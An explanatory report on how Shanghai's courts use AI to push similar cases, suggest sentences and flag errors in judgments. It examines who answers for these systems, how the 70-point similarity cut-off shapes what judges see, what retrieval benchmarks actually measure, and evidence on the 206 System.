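# AI case recommendation and case assistance in Shanghai's courts: how the systems are governed and who answers for them

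## What are these systems, and why did Shanghai's courts build them?

Courts in Shanghai use software to help judges decide cases and to check their decisions. The software finds similar past cases, looks for gaps in the evidence, suggests criminal sentences, drafts parts of documents, and alerts court staff when a judgment looks mistaken or inconsistent with others. The first system dates from 2012. The newest, which the courts put out to tender in about 2025 and 2026, rely on large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes ordinary text.

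The newest design would work roughly as follows. When a judge opens the electronic file of a case, an assistant panel shows how many similar cases the software has found. One click brings up a list, with a score for how well each case matches. When she opens one, she sees the full judgment, with the passages that produced the match highlighted, and she can compare it with the parties, the sum at stake and the disputed issues in her own case. This function, which runs without the judge requesting it, is called similar-case push. It differs from similar-case search, which a judge carries out herself and which is mandatory in some situations.

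These details come from *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender document in which the Shanghai High People's Court (上海高院) told suppliers what it wanted for the case-assistance part of its programme. This tender and the court's others are good evidence of what the court ordered, but they are no evidence that suppliers delivered the products or that the products work.

Suppose a judge follows the first case on the software's list, the software missed a difference between that case and hers, and her judgment is wrong. She signed it, and under China's judicial responsibility system judges answer for the cases they decide. But her court bought the software and gave her the list, a company built the software, and the losing party may never have known the list existed. The country's highest court has ruled that AI may assist judges but may not decide for them. The final decision is therefore the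 judge's, but it is much less clear what the ruling means for the court, the company and the losing party.

### Courts, prosecutors and past cases

China has four levels of court, with the Supreme People's Court (SPC) at the top and high, intermediate and basic people's courts below it. Shanghai has the rank of a province, so it has its own high court, with intermediate and basic courts beneath it and a few specialised ones such as the Shanghai Financial Court. Most cases start in a basic court, and a party who loses can normally appeal once. The high court hears cases and also runs the software programme for the whole city, which is the main reason it matters here.

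The SPC also makes rules by issuing judicial interpretations, through which it tells lower courts how to apply a statute, and policy opinions on how courts should work, including how they may use AI. The procuratorate, which is separate from the courts, is the state body that prosecutes crimes and supervises legal proceedings. In every public prosecution, it is therefore both a party to the case and the supervisor of the court hearing it.

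In a common-law country such as England, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds lower courts in later cases. Chinese judges decide cases under statutes and judicial interpretations, and earlier judgments do not bind them in that way. The main exception, a partial one, is the guiding case, a past case that the SPC has selected and that courts should refer to when they meet a similar one. The SPC keeps guiding cases in its People's Court Case Database, along with a larger number of reference cases that carry less weight. Shanghai's new push function is meant to draw on this database.

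Guiding cases carry some practical weight. In a second tender, *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, which covers the supervision of judges, 上海高院 commissioned a program to check how criminal judgments address a guiding case that has come up. But most of the cases a judge sees on such a list are not binding. They can still influence her, which is one reason why responsibility for a recommended case is hard to assign.

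### The problems the courts wanted to solve

The systems are meant to serve a goal known by the slogan "similar judgments for similar cases". Du (2019) explains in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* that the SPC means a judge should apply the same criteria that her own court and the courts above it applied in earlier cases, or that appear in other similar cases with guiding significance. The SPC promoted the idea during the judicial reforms of 2014 to 2017 as a way to supervise trials, and hoped AI would make it feasible.

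Those reforms help to explain the timing. They were meant to reduce court presidents' and division heads' control over individual rulings, so that the judges who heard a case would decide it and answer for it. *论数字法院* ("On the Digital Court") (贾, 2024), by Jia Yu, president of the Shanghai High People's Court, gives the official view of what followed. Jia writes that courts did not carry out the reform fully or accurately, and that the results included inconsistent rulings and elementary mistakes in judgments. Software offered court leaders a way to monitor cases without going back to approving each one.

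His second complaint is about workload. Courts nationwide accepted some 13 million cases in 2012 and 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges hardly grew. In 2022 each judge with a decision-making post in a basic court closed 274 cases on average, more than one every working day, and in nine provinces the average was above 300. These are national figures, not Shanghai's. 贾 argues that under such pressure judges put finishing on time ahead of quality. The ordinary safeguards, appeals and spot checks of closed files, catch errors late and at random. Sham lawsuits, uneven application of the law and misuse of discretion often came to light only when a party petitioned or the public complained.

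He gives a striking example of misuse of discretion. When Shanghai's courts screened their data, they found that the clients of certain legal representatives received suspended sentences far more often than normal, and they treated the pattern as a serious corruption risk. This is probably the best argument in his article for large-scale screening, because no single judgment would have revealed the pattern. An unusual rate is a reason to look at the files, but it does not prove that anyone took a bribe.

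The high court had been making part of this case for years. Cui (2017), then the court's president, wrote in *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* that judges differ as individuals and so reach different results in the same kind of case. He argued that software could supply a common standard, reduce arbitrariness and help prevent wrongful convictions. He added that a machine has no material desires or emotional ties and so would help keep out favouritism. That last argument is weak, because the software draws on judgments those same judges wrote, and people choose which cases and rules go into it. Agreement with earlier judgments also doesn't guarantee that a decision is right. If a line of past cases rests on a mistake, software that steers judges towards agreement will help repeat it.

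### From C2J to the digital court

The first system on record is C2J. 李 and 田 (2017), in *中国法院信息化发展报告*, a yearbook on the computerisation of China's courts, say it launched in Shanghai in 2012 and was the first of its kind in the country. C2J broke judgments into parts, matched keywords, and sent the judge similar and related cases, relevant statutes and calculation tools. The idea of similar-case push is therefore more than a decade older than the language models now used for it.

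The 206 System, for criminal cases, came next. On 6 February 2017 the head of the Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees police, procuratorates and courts, visited the Shanghai High People's Court and told it to build the system, which appears to be named after that date. According to Cui, the court worked with the city's police and procuratorate and with the speech and language technology company iFlytek, and a trial run began on 3 May. The system mainly checks evidence as a case passes from police to prosecutors to judges.

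The digital court programme began in 2023, according to both Jia and the Shanghai High People's Court's tender for the case-assistance system. Jia says that earlier projects mostly moved paper procedures online, that some added to judges' work because somebody had to type in the data, and that some expensive ones went almost unused. He doesn't name any of them. His account doesn't fit well with Cui's claim, seven years earlier, that Shanghai's judges could no longer do without their assistance system, which then had 35 subsystems and up to 18,000 visits a day. Court presidents tend to describe the current system as a success and to justify it by the faults of the previous one, which is a reason to read both accounts with caution.

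The new programme started with data the courts already held. The high court processed 4.83 million judgments and rulings from six years, together with complaints, defences and other filings, into more than 1.3 billion data points, such as parties, claims, disputed issues and who had to pay. It also gained access to over 140 kinds of outside data, including population, vehicle, company and social-insurance records. Judges and technicians use this data to build warning models, which the tenders call scenario models. Each is a small program that checks for one specific problem.

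Most of the ideas come from judges in the lower courts. 上海金融法院's *数字赋能金融审判子系统项目采购需求*, a tender from the Shanghai Financial Court, lists the stages each idea goes through: proposal, modelling, wider trial, test inside the case system, feedback and improvement. By June 2024, 贾 reports, the city's courts had proposed more than 6,000 uses and built 1,390 models. Just over 320 of these models, fewer than one in four, were running inside the case-handling system, so the larger totals are a poor guide to what a judge meets in daily work.

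In phase two, the programme will extend from supervision to helping judges with the case itself, using language models, according to 上海高院's case-assistance tender. That tender cites a Party document of February 2025, so it must be later than that, and it gives the supplier twelve months from the signing of the contract. The supervision tender sets a deadline of 31 December 2026. A third tender, 上海高院's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-技术底座子系统建设项目采购需求*, covers the shared technical base, including tools to manage the written instructions given to the language models. The programme to advise judges therefore grew out of one designed to catch their mistakes, and the two still share their data and much of their technology.

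### Four functions

It helps to separate the AI in Shanghai's courts into four functions, because a judge can check some of them far more easily than others.

When the software recommends cases, the judge has to decide whether they really resemble the one she is hearing. She can read the recommended cases, but she cannot easily tell whether the software left out a better match.

Help with evidence and sentencing affects the decision more directly. In the phase-two design, a language model extracts each side's claims from the file, links them to the documents that support them, and proposes a list of the issues in dispute. The Shanghai High People's Court also wants the judge to be able to follow the chain from fact to evidence to conclusion and click through to the original page. This would help the judge check the output, but the displayed reasoning is useful only to the extent that it reflects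 how the model reached its answer, which no specification can guarantee.

The tender covers sentencing for obstructing official duties, assaulting a police officer, and dangerous driving. For the first two, the software identifies the type of defendant and the elements of the crime and calculates a base sentence. It then adjusts for factors such as surrender or youth, which can reduce the sentence by 10 to 60 per cent, takes account of the range the prosecution proposed, and recommends a range. To take an invented example, a base sentence of ten months with a 20 per cent reduction would become eight months. The tender also requires the output to include an analysis of whether the defendant might be innocent and a warning about likely public reaction. The warning is an odd addition to a sentence calculation, because public reaction is not a fact about the offence.

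The calculator for road-accident damages in the same tender assigns the lightest disability grade, the tenth, a coefficient of 0.1 and adds 0.1 for each more serious grade, so grade eight gives 0.3. A judge or a lawyer can redo that sum on paper, but nobody can redo a language model's output on what a dispute is about that way.

Document drafting ranges from case summaries to outlines of judgments. 贾 describes software that separates the agreed points from the disputed ones and produces a partly standardised judgment. In phase two, the judge can correct and lock each extracted passage, and the software then uses her version in the summary without rewriting it. An earlier, related tool was speech transcription, which the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court began to use in July 2016. 李 and 田 report that it had been used in 16 hearings by the end of October, with an accuracy above 90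 per cent "with correct use". That could still leave many errors for a clerk to find in a long hearing.

The warning models flag errors. Some look for a specific mistake. The case-assistance tender includes 12 of these for criminal cases, which check, for instance, whether the judge forgot to impose a fine or to deduct time already spent in custody. Others compare outside records with the case file and can show that a party has died or that a company no longer exists. One model already in use by 2024 found 923 suspected sham lawsuits, in which people appeared to have forged car-sale contracts to claim the auction proceeds of valuable Shanghai number plates.

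Another 11 criminal models in the tender check consistency, for example in fines for drink-driving or suspended sentences for intentional injury. A deviation warning appears when a judge's decision differs markedly from those in similar cases. It does not necessarily mean she made a mistake, because she may have had a good reason to decide differently. The warning, like the recommended list beside her file, depends on which past cases the software has counted as similar.

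## How does the system choose which cases to show a judge?

The phase-two push function would use a language model to compare the judge's case with those in the national database and score each past case by how closely it matches. The software would then hide every case that scores below 70. The Shanghai High People's Court listed these steps in its case-assistance tender but did not include the formula for the score.

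### From the case file to the list

A large language model first reads the electronic case file and extracts what the claimant wants, along with the facts and reasons behind the claim. For this, the supplier has to connect Shanghai's system to the Faxin legal foundation model, which is designed for legal text. The supplier does not build that model, so at least part of the decision about which cases count as similar comes from a product that somebody else runs.

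For 14 types of case, the court also ordered a finer breakdown, with more than 1,000 elements in all. In a bank-loan dispute, these include the principal, the person who pledged security and the sum on which overdue interest is charged. The judge can look up the extraction rules and correct the results by hand. It is unclear whether these corrections would change the list of similar cases. If they don't, an extraction mistake could produce a list of cases that closely match the wrong claim.

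Next, the software compares the extracted material with the People's Court Case Database "on several dimensions" and returns a score for each case. The database holds only selected cases, so it leaves out ordinary judgments, which make up most of what courts do. If 200 ordinary judgments settled a point one way and a single reference case settled it the other way, the push function would show the judge the reference case. That may well be what the SPC wants, but a judge should not read the list as a sample of how courts usually decide.

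The software then drops the cases below 70 and sorts the rest into three lists. The judge first sees a priority list of cases that resemble the present one in facts, claims and disputed issues. The other two lists hold cases with similar facts and cases with similar claims. The court did not order a list for cases that share only a disputed issue. A past case decided on the same legal question therefore has no obvious place if the facts and the remedy sought were different, although a lawyer arguing by analogy might want to find it.

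Each entry also has a label for the type of case, such as "reference case". The highlighted passages on facts and claims show the judge where the cases are similar, but not why the model scored one case 82 and another 68.

If the software finds no cases, the assistant panel shows no count. The judge then cannot tell whether the database holds nothing relevant or holds a dozen cases that scored 69. She can type her own description into a free-text search, which also relies on a language model, and in some situations she must search anyway.

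The same part of the system would also push answers from Fadawang, a national collection of legal questions and answers for judges. For these, the court did specify that the software should weight and combine several measures of similarity. Among the close matches, answers from Shanghai's courts come first because the court considers local answers more useful. An answer from another province could rank below a slightly weaker match from Shanghai. This ordering serves consistency within the city better than across the country.

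A separate rule applies in the element guidance module, a set of checklists covering 166 points in 12 types of dispute. If a tenant asks for a deposit back, for instance, the software brings up the check on deposits. If staff have attached past cases to a point by hand, the software adds none of its own. Otherwise it shows three cases, which it finds by searching for the name of the point and the type of dispute.

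The tender sets no minimum score for these three cases, so the third may be a poor match where only two good ones exist. The rule also gives whoever maintains the checklist a good deal of influence, because one hand-picked case replaces the automatic three for every judge who reaches that point in that type of dispute. The software fills in the rank of a case it has found, such as guiding or ordinary, but leaves the rank of a hand-entered case blank until somebody adds it.

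### A worked example

The court did not say how the push function should combine the dimensions into one score. The simplest assumption is a weighted average, as with the Fadawang answers:

score = (weight for facts × facts) + (weight for claims × claims) + (weight for issues × issues)

The weights add up to 1. The weights and cases below are invented. A buyer sues a dealer for a refund because the dealer sold him a used car without telling him about an earlier crash. In case A, another car buyer sued for a refund after a similar sale. Case B also concerned a refund, but for a different kind of product. The facts of case C were close to those of the present case, but the buyer asked only for the cost of repairs.

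| Past case | Facts | Claims | Issues | Score with weights 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | Score with weights 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 75 | 82.5 | 85 |
| B | 60 | 95 | 70 | 73.5 | 69 (hidden) |
| C | 85 | 50 | 60 | 67 (hidden) | 73 |

The four disputes are the same, but the judge sees cases A and B with the first set of weights and cases A and C with the second, which puts more weight on facts. If the court in case C had closely examined what a dealer must tell a buyer about past damage, the judge would see that discussion only with the second set.

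The cut-off matters just as much. At 65 she would see all three cases under either set of weights, and at 75 she would see only A. The method of combining the scores matters too. If the software required at least 70 on every dimension, B would fail on facts and C on claims, leaving only A. Even with the same settings, an update to the language model could change the list. If a new version scored every pair five points lower, B would fall from 73.5 to 68.5 under the first weights and drop off the list.

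Whoever sets the weights and the threshold therefore decides which cases the judge sees before she exercises her own judgment. The high court set the threshold itself, at 70, but did not explain why it chose that number. It also did not say who sets the weights, which could be the court, the supplier or whoever runs the Faxin model. A score of 70 does not mean a 70% probability that the case is relevant, and its meaning depends entirely on how the model calculates scores. The court could choose a sensible threshold by asking judges to grade a sample of past cases, then counting how many useful ones each possible threshold would exclude. The specification for the push function does not include such an exercise.

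Any method of finding cases will miss some, including a keyword search or a colleague's recommendation from memory. But a judge who searches by keyword knows which words she used and can try others. When the system pushes cases to her, she does not know the weights it used or which cases narrowly missed being selected. She can mark a pushed case as inaccurate in the element guidance module, but she cannot report an omitted case if she does not know about it.

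### Similar wording and similar law

Even with well-chosen weights, the software may measure the wrong kind of similarity. Two cases are alike in law when the same rule applies to both for the same reasons, but the software compares their texts. Early systems such as C2J matched keywords. Newer systems often turn each text into a long list of numbers and treat two texts as similar when their numbers are close, which lets them match passages that express the same thing in different words. Cases with similar texts are usually alike in law too, since people describe similar events in similar language. The comparison can go wrong when one small fact changes the legal result, or when the same rule applies to cases described very differently.

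A defendant who surrenders voluntarily can receive a lighter sentence. Software easily recognises the standard phrase for voluntary surrender, but it may miss the same fact when the file records that the defendant's parents went with him to the police, or that he ran to the station after his sister scolded him. Shuai Yinan, then a doctoral student at East China University of Political Science and Law, gives these examples in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* ("The Practical Possibility and Essential Limitation of AI-Assisted Adjudication", 2020).

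Robbery in a home shows the opposite problem. Some offenders enter a home to rob the people in it. Others enter to steal and use violence only when someone confronts them. The law can treat both as robbery in a home, but a judge looking for comparable cases would want to know which kind she is reading about. Shuai argues that software struggles to recover this from a judgment, so it tags both kinds as robbery in a home and recommends whatever judgments cite the same clause of the criminal code.

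These examples predate current language models, which would probably understand the sentence about the sister, so that part of the criticism is now somewhat weaker. Another of Shuai's examples remains more relevant because it does not depend on reading ability. Before the SPC settled how to treat the theft of virtual property, such as items in online games, some courts convicted defendants of theft and others of illegally obtaining computer data. The software selected cases largely by the charge the prosecutor had chosen, so one party to the trial influenced what the judge read on the question in dispute. If the prosecutor charged theft, the judge saw theft cases and none of the computer-crime cases, and vice versa.

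A similar problem arises in civil cases involving loan fraud. In one kind of scheme, which Shuai also discusses, the lender inflates the debt or has the borrower sign false contracts, and moves money between accounts to create a paper trail. The documents can look just like those in an honest loan dispute, so a system that compares documents may well match the two cases. Because documents can mislead in this way, the SPC told courts in 2018 to look harder at the evidence in private lending cases. Earlier judgments may reflect a more trusting approach, and a similarity score does not by itself account for a change in judicial policy.

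Judges in Shanghai have also raised concerns. In *从经验理性到数字理性* ("From Empirical Reason to Digital Reason"), Xiao Kai, Ji Xiaotong and Niu Yuanhong (2024), of the Hongkou District People's Court, discuss systems that push cases to judges within their case-handling software. They support these systems, which they see as a way to carry out the guiding-case policy through reasoning by analogy, and say the systems benefit fairness, efficiency and governance. But they also identify difficulties with infrastructure, information processing, algorithm governance, and how judges refer to and cite the cases they receive.

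They propose that courts build up the underlying data around the People's Court Case Database, base the search algorithm on a map of the legally important elements in each type of case, and add warnings for judgments that depart from similar ones. The element map is the most relevant to the problem of wording. If the software compared "purpose on entry: theft" with "purpose on entry: robbery", it might detect the difference that it misses when comparing whole texts. Somebody would still have to decide which elements matter, and the software would not compare any fact left off the map.

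The phase-two design fits the first remedy and partly fits the second. None of the three remedies deals directly with citation, and the push function does little to address it either. The panel counts the cases the software has shown, but the tender contains no function in this part of the system to record which of them the judge relied on. The count therefore does not show whether she followed a case without citing it.

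### How accurate is case retrieval?

Researchers have measured how well software finds similar Chinese cases, mostly on two public test sets, LeCaRD and LeCaRDv2. Each consists of queries, which describe the facts of a criminal case, and past judgments that people have graded for relevance. LeCaRD has 107 queries and 10,700 candidate judgments, according to the survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026). LeCaRDv2 has 800 queries and 55,192 candidates, according to *Cassette* (2026), which proposes a new retrieval method.

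The most useful recent evidence comes from *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026), which examined what a good score on these tests measures. The study compared several kinds of software on the same candidate cases, using both LeCaRD sets and a smaller third set from CAIL2022, a Chinese legal AI competition.

Their main measure, NDCG@10, scores the first ten results. A case with the top relevance grade earns four points, the next grade two and the lowest relevant grade one, and these points count for less the further down the list a case appears. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If a query has just one relevant case and the software puts it second instead of first, the score drops from 1 to about 0.63. A score of 0.88 therefore does not mean that 88 per cent of the cases were relevant.

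Liu and colleagues compared three ways of ranking cases. The first, BM25, is an old, simple formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The second uses trained systems, which learn from examples. Of these, KELLER, which uses a language model to split each case into crimes and the facts behind them, did best on both LeCaRD sets, while Qwen3-8B-Reranker, a general ranking model, did best on CAIL2022. The third, a deliberately crude method, put every case with the same main charge as the query first and used BM25 to order the cases within each group.

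| Test set | Queries tested | Shared words (BM25) | Best trained system | Same charge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 | 160 | 0.742 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| LeCaRD | 104 | 0.682 | 0.845 | 0.820 |
| CAIL2022 | 40 | 0.764 | 0.851 | 0.831 |

On LeCaRDv2, the crude rule closed 99.2 per cent of the gap between BM25 and KELLER, the best trained system. It closed 84.3 per cent on LeCaRD and about 77 per cent on CAIL2022, though CAIL2022's 40 queries are too few to support much of a conclusion.

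This is largely because of how people graded the cases. In LeCaRDv2, a case can earn the top grades only if the key legal elements of the crime match, and those elements mostly determine the charge. As a result, 97 per cent of candidates with the same charge count as relevant, against 22 per cent of those with a different one. A system can score very well just by recognising the crime.

This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether such software would help a judge. A judge in a drunk-driving trial already knows the charge and needs help finding which of many drunk-driving cases most resemble hers. When Liu and colleagues ranked only candidates with the same charge, KELLER's lead over simple word-matching on LeCaRDv2, the largest set, shrank from 0.103 to 0.026. On the other two sets, they could not distinguish its lead from zero.

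The paper says that its result concerns the tests and does not prove that any particular system works by matching charges. However, it reports some separate evidence about one system. *GLIER* (2026), another recent retrieval method, lost 16.39 points on a different accuracy measure when its developers removed the information about charges.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that a system that focuses on charges can miss relevant cases with a different charge from the query. In LeCaRD, 42.3 per cent of the relevant cases were of this kind. KELLER placed 66 per cent of the relevant same-charge cases in its first ten results, but only 26 per cent of those with a different charge. BM25, which ignores charges and performed worse overall, found 37 per cent of the same-charge cases and 38 per cent of the others.

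One such pair in the study involved a theft that became a robbery when the thief used violence to escape. A defence lawyer who argues that the prosecutor chose too serious a charge would want to see cases decided under the lesser charge. If Shanghai's software behaved like KELLER, it would tend to rank those cases lower. Shuai's point about virtual property, made six years earlier and without measurements, closely fits this pattern.

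The finding has weaknesses, because the program that extracted the charges made some mistakes and no lawyer checked whether the different-charge cases were comparable. However, a strong language model also ranked candidates for 18 queries without seeing the charges or grades. Given one relevant and one irrelevant case, it put the relevant one higher about 82 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for a simple comparison of the wording. That suggests the likeness is real, though 18 queries is a small sample and a language model is a poor substitute for a judge. Re-weighting the scores to move different-charge cases back up the ranking did not work on new queries.

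Results on one collection of cases also transfer badly to another. Liu and colleagues trained a small program on LeCaRDv2 to predict the charge from the facts. It was right 92.5 per cent of the time on that collection, but only 36.3 per cent on LeCaRD and 41.0 per cent on CAIL2022. The developers of at least one of the tested systems had also used LeCaRDv2 for training, and Liu and colleagues could not rule out earlier exposure to it for any of the main systems.

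Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. *GLIER* counts only the top grade as relevant on LeCaRD but the top two grades on LeCaRDv2. *Cassette* reports results for the first 30 cases on LeCaRDv2, far more than a judge is likely to read.

None of these studies tested Shanghai's system. The LeCaRD sets contain only criminal cases, whereas much of the push function seems designed for civil disputes, since it compares claims. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* lists two test sets closer to the court's needs. MUSER covers facts, disputes and laws in civil cases, and ELAM has 5,000 pairs of cases with model explanations of why they match. ELAM might help to check whether the highlighted passages account for a match.

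The high court could also build a test from its own cases and have its judges do the grading. But the tender gives neither an accuracy figure nor an accuracy target for the push function. It requires at least a month's trial run and lets the court reject work with obvious defects. A supplier could deliver every screen on the list and pass the trial without showing how many useful cases the cut-off at 70 leaves out.

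## What does the 206 System do in criminal cases, and what changed when it was used?

The 206 System covers a criminal case from the police investigation to the judgment. At each stage, the software compares the file with a list of required evidence or with past cases, and shows the result to the officer, prosecutor or judge in charge. Police and prosecutors see these results long before the judge receives the file, so the results can influence her judgment even if she never looks at them.

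### From the police station to the courtroom

If police suspect a man of robbing a woman in her flat, the 206 System gives them a checklist of evidence for that crime. Its builders wrote separate checklists for opening a case, arrest, the end of the investigation, the decision to prosecute, and trial. In 2017 these covered 18 crimes, according to Cui. *China uses AI assistive tech on court trial for first time* (Jiang, 2019) reports that by January 2019 the system held guides for 102 common types of case. The system also offered model questions for police interviews and could write up the interview record.

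When the officers want to arrest the man, the system shows them which key evidence is missing and which items have flaws. He Fan, who ran the Supreme People's Court's judicial reform planning office, described this step to the press in July 2017, Yicai Global reported. If the file contains the victim's statement and a street video but no fingerprint report, an officer can still send someone to the flat that week. A judge who notices the gap a year later can do much less about it, which is probably the best argument for putting such software in police stations.

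The system also looks for contradictions. It extracts the time, place, people, actions and consequences from each document, and it can detect conflicts between a suspect's successive confessions, Ma Changshan, a Shanghai law professor who studies the system, told Wang (2019) in *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice*. If the man first said he went in alone at nine, and later said his cousin opened the door at eleven, an officer would see the conflict.

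However, the software cannot show her which version is true, and the absence of contradictions proves little. Two statements will agree if an officer copied one into the other, and a suspect under pressure can repeat the same false confession three times. Investigators who know what the software checks can also write records that pass. Cui's list of functions includes audio and video recording of the whole process, which would protect against forced confessions better than any comparison of texts.

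The file then goes to the prosecutors, who in China decide whether police may formally arrest a suspect, which usually means custody. The 2017 design included two aids for this decision, a check of the legal conditions for arrest and an assessment of the danger the suspect would pose to society. *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin's summary of their research on the system, describes a prosecutor in a theft case who within minutes receives similar cases, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect, and a likely sentence.

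He Fan gave another example. A prosecutor who wants to bring charges might learn from the system that 80 per cent of similar cases ended without a prosecution. That figure would be useful if the cases were really alike, but if prosecutors dropped most of them because the sums involved were trivial, it would be a poor guide to a robbery at knifepoint. The prosecutor would have to read some of the cases to find out why they were dropped.

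Prosecutors in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, later tested a tool that proposes the charge itself. The Decoder describes it as an extension of the 206 System. The tool's developers told the South China Morning Post that it chose the charge with more than 97 per cent accuracy from a verbal description of the case. That accuracy may not hold for other files, because the charge predictor built by Liu and colleagues did far worse on new collections of cases.

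On 23 January 2019 the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court became the first court to use the 206 System formally at a trial, in a robbery and murder case. Everyone in the courtroom, including the public gallery, could see a screen. When the judge, prosecutor or defence asked aloud for a piece of evidence, such as surveillance video from a building's entrance or the defendant's psychiatric report, the system displayed it. It also transcribed the hearing and identified speakers by their roles, according to Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*.

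Jiang's headline is too broad in presenting this as the first use of AI at a trial in China. Sixth Tone notes that other courtrooms already had different AI tools, and another Shanghai court had used speech transcription since 2016. Guo Weiqing, who praised the system as a protection against wrongful convictions, was president of the court and chief judge in this case, so he was not a neutral observer. Neither report mentions any gap or contradiction that the system found. The trial showed that a court could use the system to present a complicated file clearly, which is a much smaller achievement than preventing a wrongful conviction.

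The defence could also call up evidence on those screens. But the reports do not mention anyone displaying the prompts that the system had earlier given the police and prosecutors, which would have interested a defence lawyer more. If the software had flagged a key item of evidence as flawed in the first week, the lawyer would want to know what the police did about it.

According to Jiang, more than 400 people from the courts, procuratorates and police and more than 300 from iFlytek worked on the project over its first two years, and other provinces and cities began trials in May 2018. Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019) reports that police, prosecutors and judges in the city used the system on more than 31,000 criminal cases between July 2017 and April 2019. Wu and Lin write that Shanghai expects to use it in all criminal cases. These figures show more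 about the system's reach than its benefits, because none of them show how often a prompt led an officer to collect missing evidence or a prosecutor to release a suspect.

### How the software arrives at a sentence

Sentencing software is older than the 206 System. In 2006, a district court in Zibo, Shandong Province, introduced a program developed with a technology company, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025). Such software can either predict a sentence from past court decisions or calculate one from a rule.

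The 206 System's suggestions are mainly predictive. Wu and Lin describe a deep-learning model, a program that finds patterns in large numbers of examples, in this case past verdicts. It considers more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven him, and estimates what courts would usually do with such a defendant.

The phase-two design for three offences looks more like a calculation. The case-assistance tender lists the facts that the software should find in the file:

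| Offence | Facts that raise the sentence | Facts that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructing official duties | Severity of injuries, social impact, repeat offending | Youth, old age, surrender, meritorious service |
| Assaulting a police officer | Severity of injuries, a weapon, inciting a crowd, repeat offending | Youth, old age, surrender, meritorious service |
| Dangerous driving | Responsibility for an accident, fleeing, driving on a motorway, overloading, speeding, no licence, forged plates, earlier drink-driving | Accepting guilt and punishment, surrender, confession, meritorious service, compensation |

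Meritorious service usually means helping the police with another crime. For dangerous driving, the software also has to assess the driver's blood alcohol level. The entry for this offence does not include the analysis of possible innocence that the court ordered for the other two offences.

Suppose a man assaults a police officer and then surrenders. The numbers here are invented. The software sets a baseline of 20 months, adds 10 per cent because he used a weapon, and takes off 20 per cent because he surrendered. If it adds the percentages together before applying them, the net change is minus 10 per cent:

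20 × (1 + 0.10 − 0.20) = 18 months

If it applies them one after the other, the result is slightly different:

20 × 1.10 × 0.80 = 17.6 months

The choice matters more when the adjustments are large. With reductions of 40 and 30 per cent, the first method gives 6 months and the second gives 8.4. The tender's entries for the three offences do not state which method the software should use. They also do not require the calculator to be tested against the SPC's sentencing guidelines for common crimes, which a court could do by running a few dozen examples with known answers.

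People can disagree much more about the percentages than about the arithmetic. If the software could use the tender's whole range of 10 to 60 per cent for surrender alone, the man with the weapon could get anywhere from 10 to 20 months. Somebody has to choose the percentage. An answer of 18 months looks precise, but users can't see that choice unless the screen also shows the 20 per cent.

The software also has to find the right facts. If it missed the surrender because the file never used the standard phrase, as in Shuai's examples, it would suggest 22 months instead of 18. A judge could easily spot the mistake if she saw the list of facts the software used, but not if she saw only the suggested range.

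The tender doesn't specify what the software does with the prosecution's proposed range. The software could show that range beside its own, or it could move its own suggestion towards the prosecutor's. In the second case, a calculation of 18 months and a proposal of 22 might produce a suggestion of 20. For dangerous driving, the court asked for a range that "links up with" the prosecution's recommendation, which could mean either. If the software does blend the two, a judge who uses it to check the prosecutor's proposal is comparing that proposal with a suggestion partly based on it.

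A further tender, *上海“数字政法”（法院配套）子系统建设项目采购需求*, covers the court's side of a new case-handling network that links police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. Under this design, the court compares its sentencing model's suggestion with the prosecutor's recommendation. If the judge decides the recommendation needs to change, the software drafts a letter to the procuratorate for her to approve. This comparison is sensible, provided the model's suggestion is independent of the prosecutor's recommendation.

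The same tender also connects a sentencing model to cases on appeal, and uses the same name for the model at trial and on appeal. If the courts do use one model for both, and it gives too little weight to surrender, the appeal judge will see the same mistaken number as the trial judge and may take it as confirmation. An appeal should review the sentence afresh, and a shared model would make that less likely.

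A separate function in the network would use a language model to summarise the two sides' arguments, compare similar cases, and offer the judge a sentencing range or a general leaning. The judge could get one suggestion from the calculator and a different one from this function, and the tender contains no rule for cases where the two differ. Its performance targets include cutting average handling time by at least one working day per case, but none concerns the accuracy of a suggested sentence.

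### Wu and Lin's figures

Wu and Lin's *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025) is the main published evidence on what changed in practice. It examined the 206 System in three settings within criminal proceedings, using fieldwork and data from Shanghai's procuratorate. Their summary, *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, reports that cases took 23 per cent less time to complete with AI assistance. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it.

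Judges accepted AI-supported recommendations more often than the rest, by 10.2 percentage points. They rejected 24.2 per cent of the AI-supported recommendations and 34.4 per cent of the others, so rejections were about 30 per cent less common with AI. This difference is substantial if the two groups of cases were comparable, but the summary does not give the number of cases, the period or the method used to match the groups, and it does not mention random assignment.

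Without random assignment or careful matching, a difference in the cases could produce the whole result. Suppose that judges accept 80 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 per cent in complex ones, and that simple cases take 10 days and complex ones 20. Suppose also that the AI has no effect on any of this. If prosecutors used it mostly on simple cases, the figures might look like this:

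| Invented figures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 86% | 52% |
| Complex cases | 14% | 48% |
| Recommendations accepted | 75.8% | 65.6% |
| Average handling time | 11.4 days | 14.8 days |

These invented groups reproduce both published results, including the 23 per cent saving in time, even though the tool in the example has no effect. They are not evidence that prosecutors chose cases this way, but it would be quite natural for prosecutors to do so, because the early checklists covered only certain crimes and software can handle a drink-driving case more easily than an unusual fraud.

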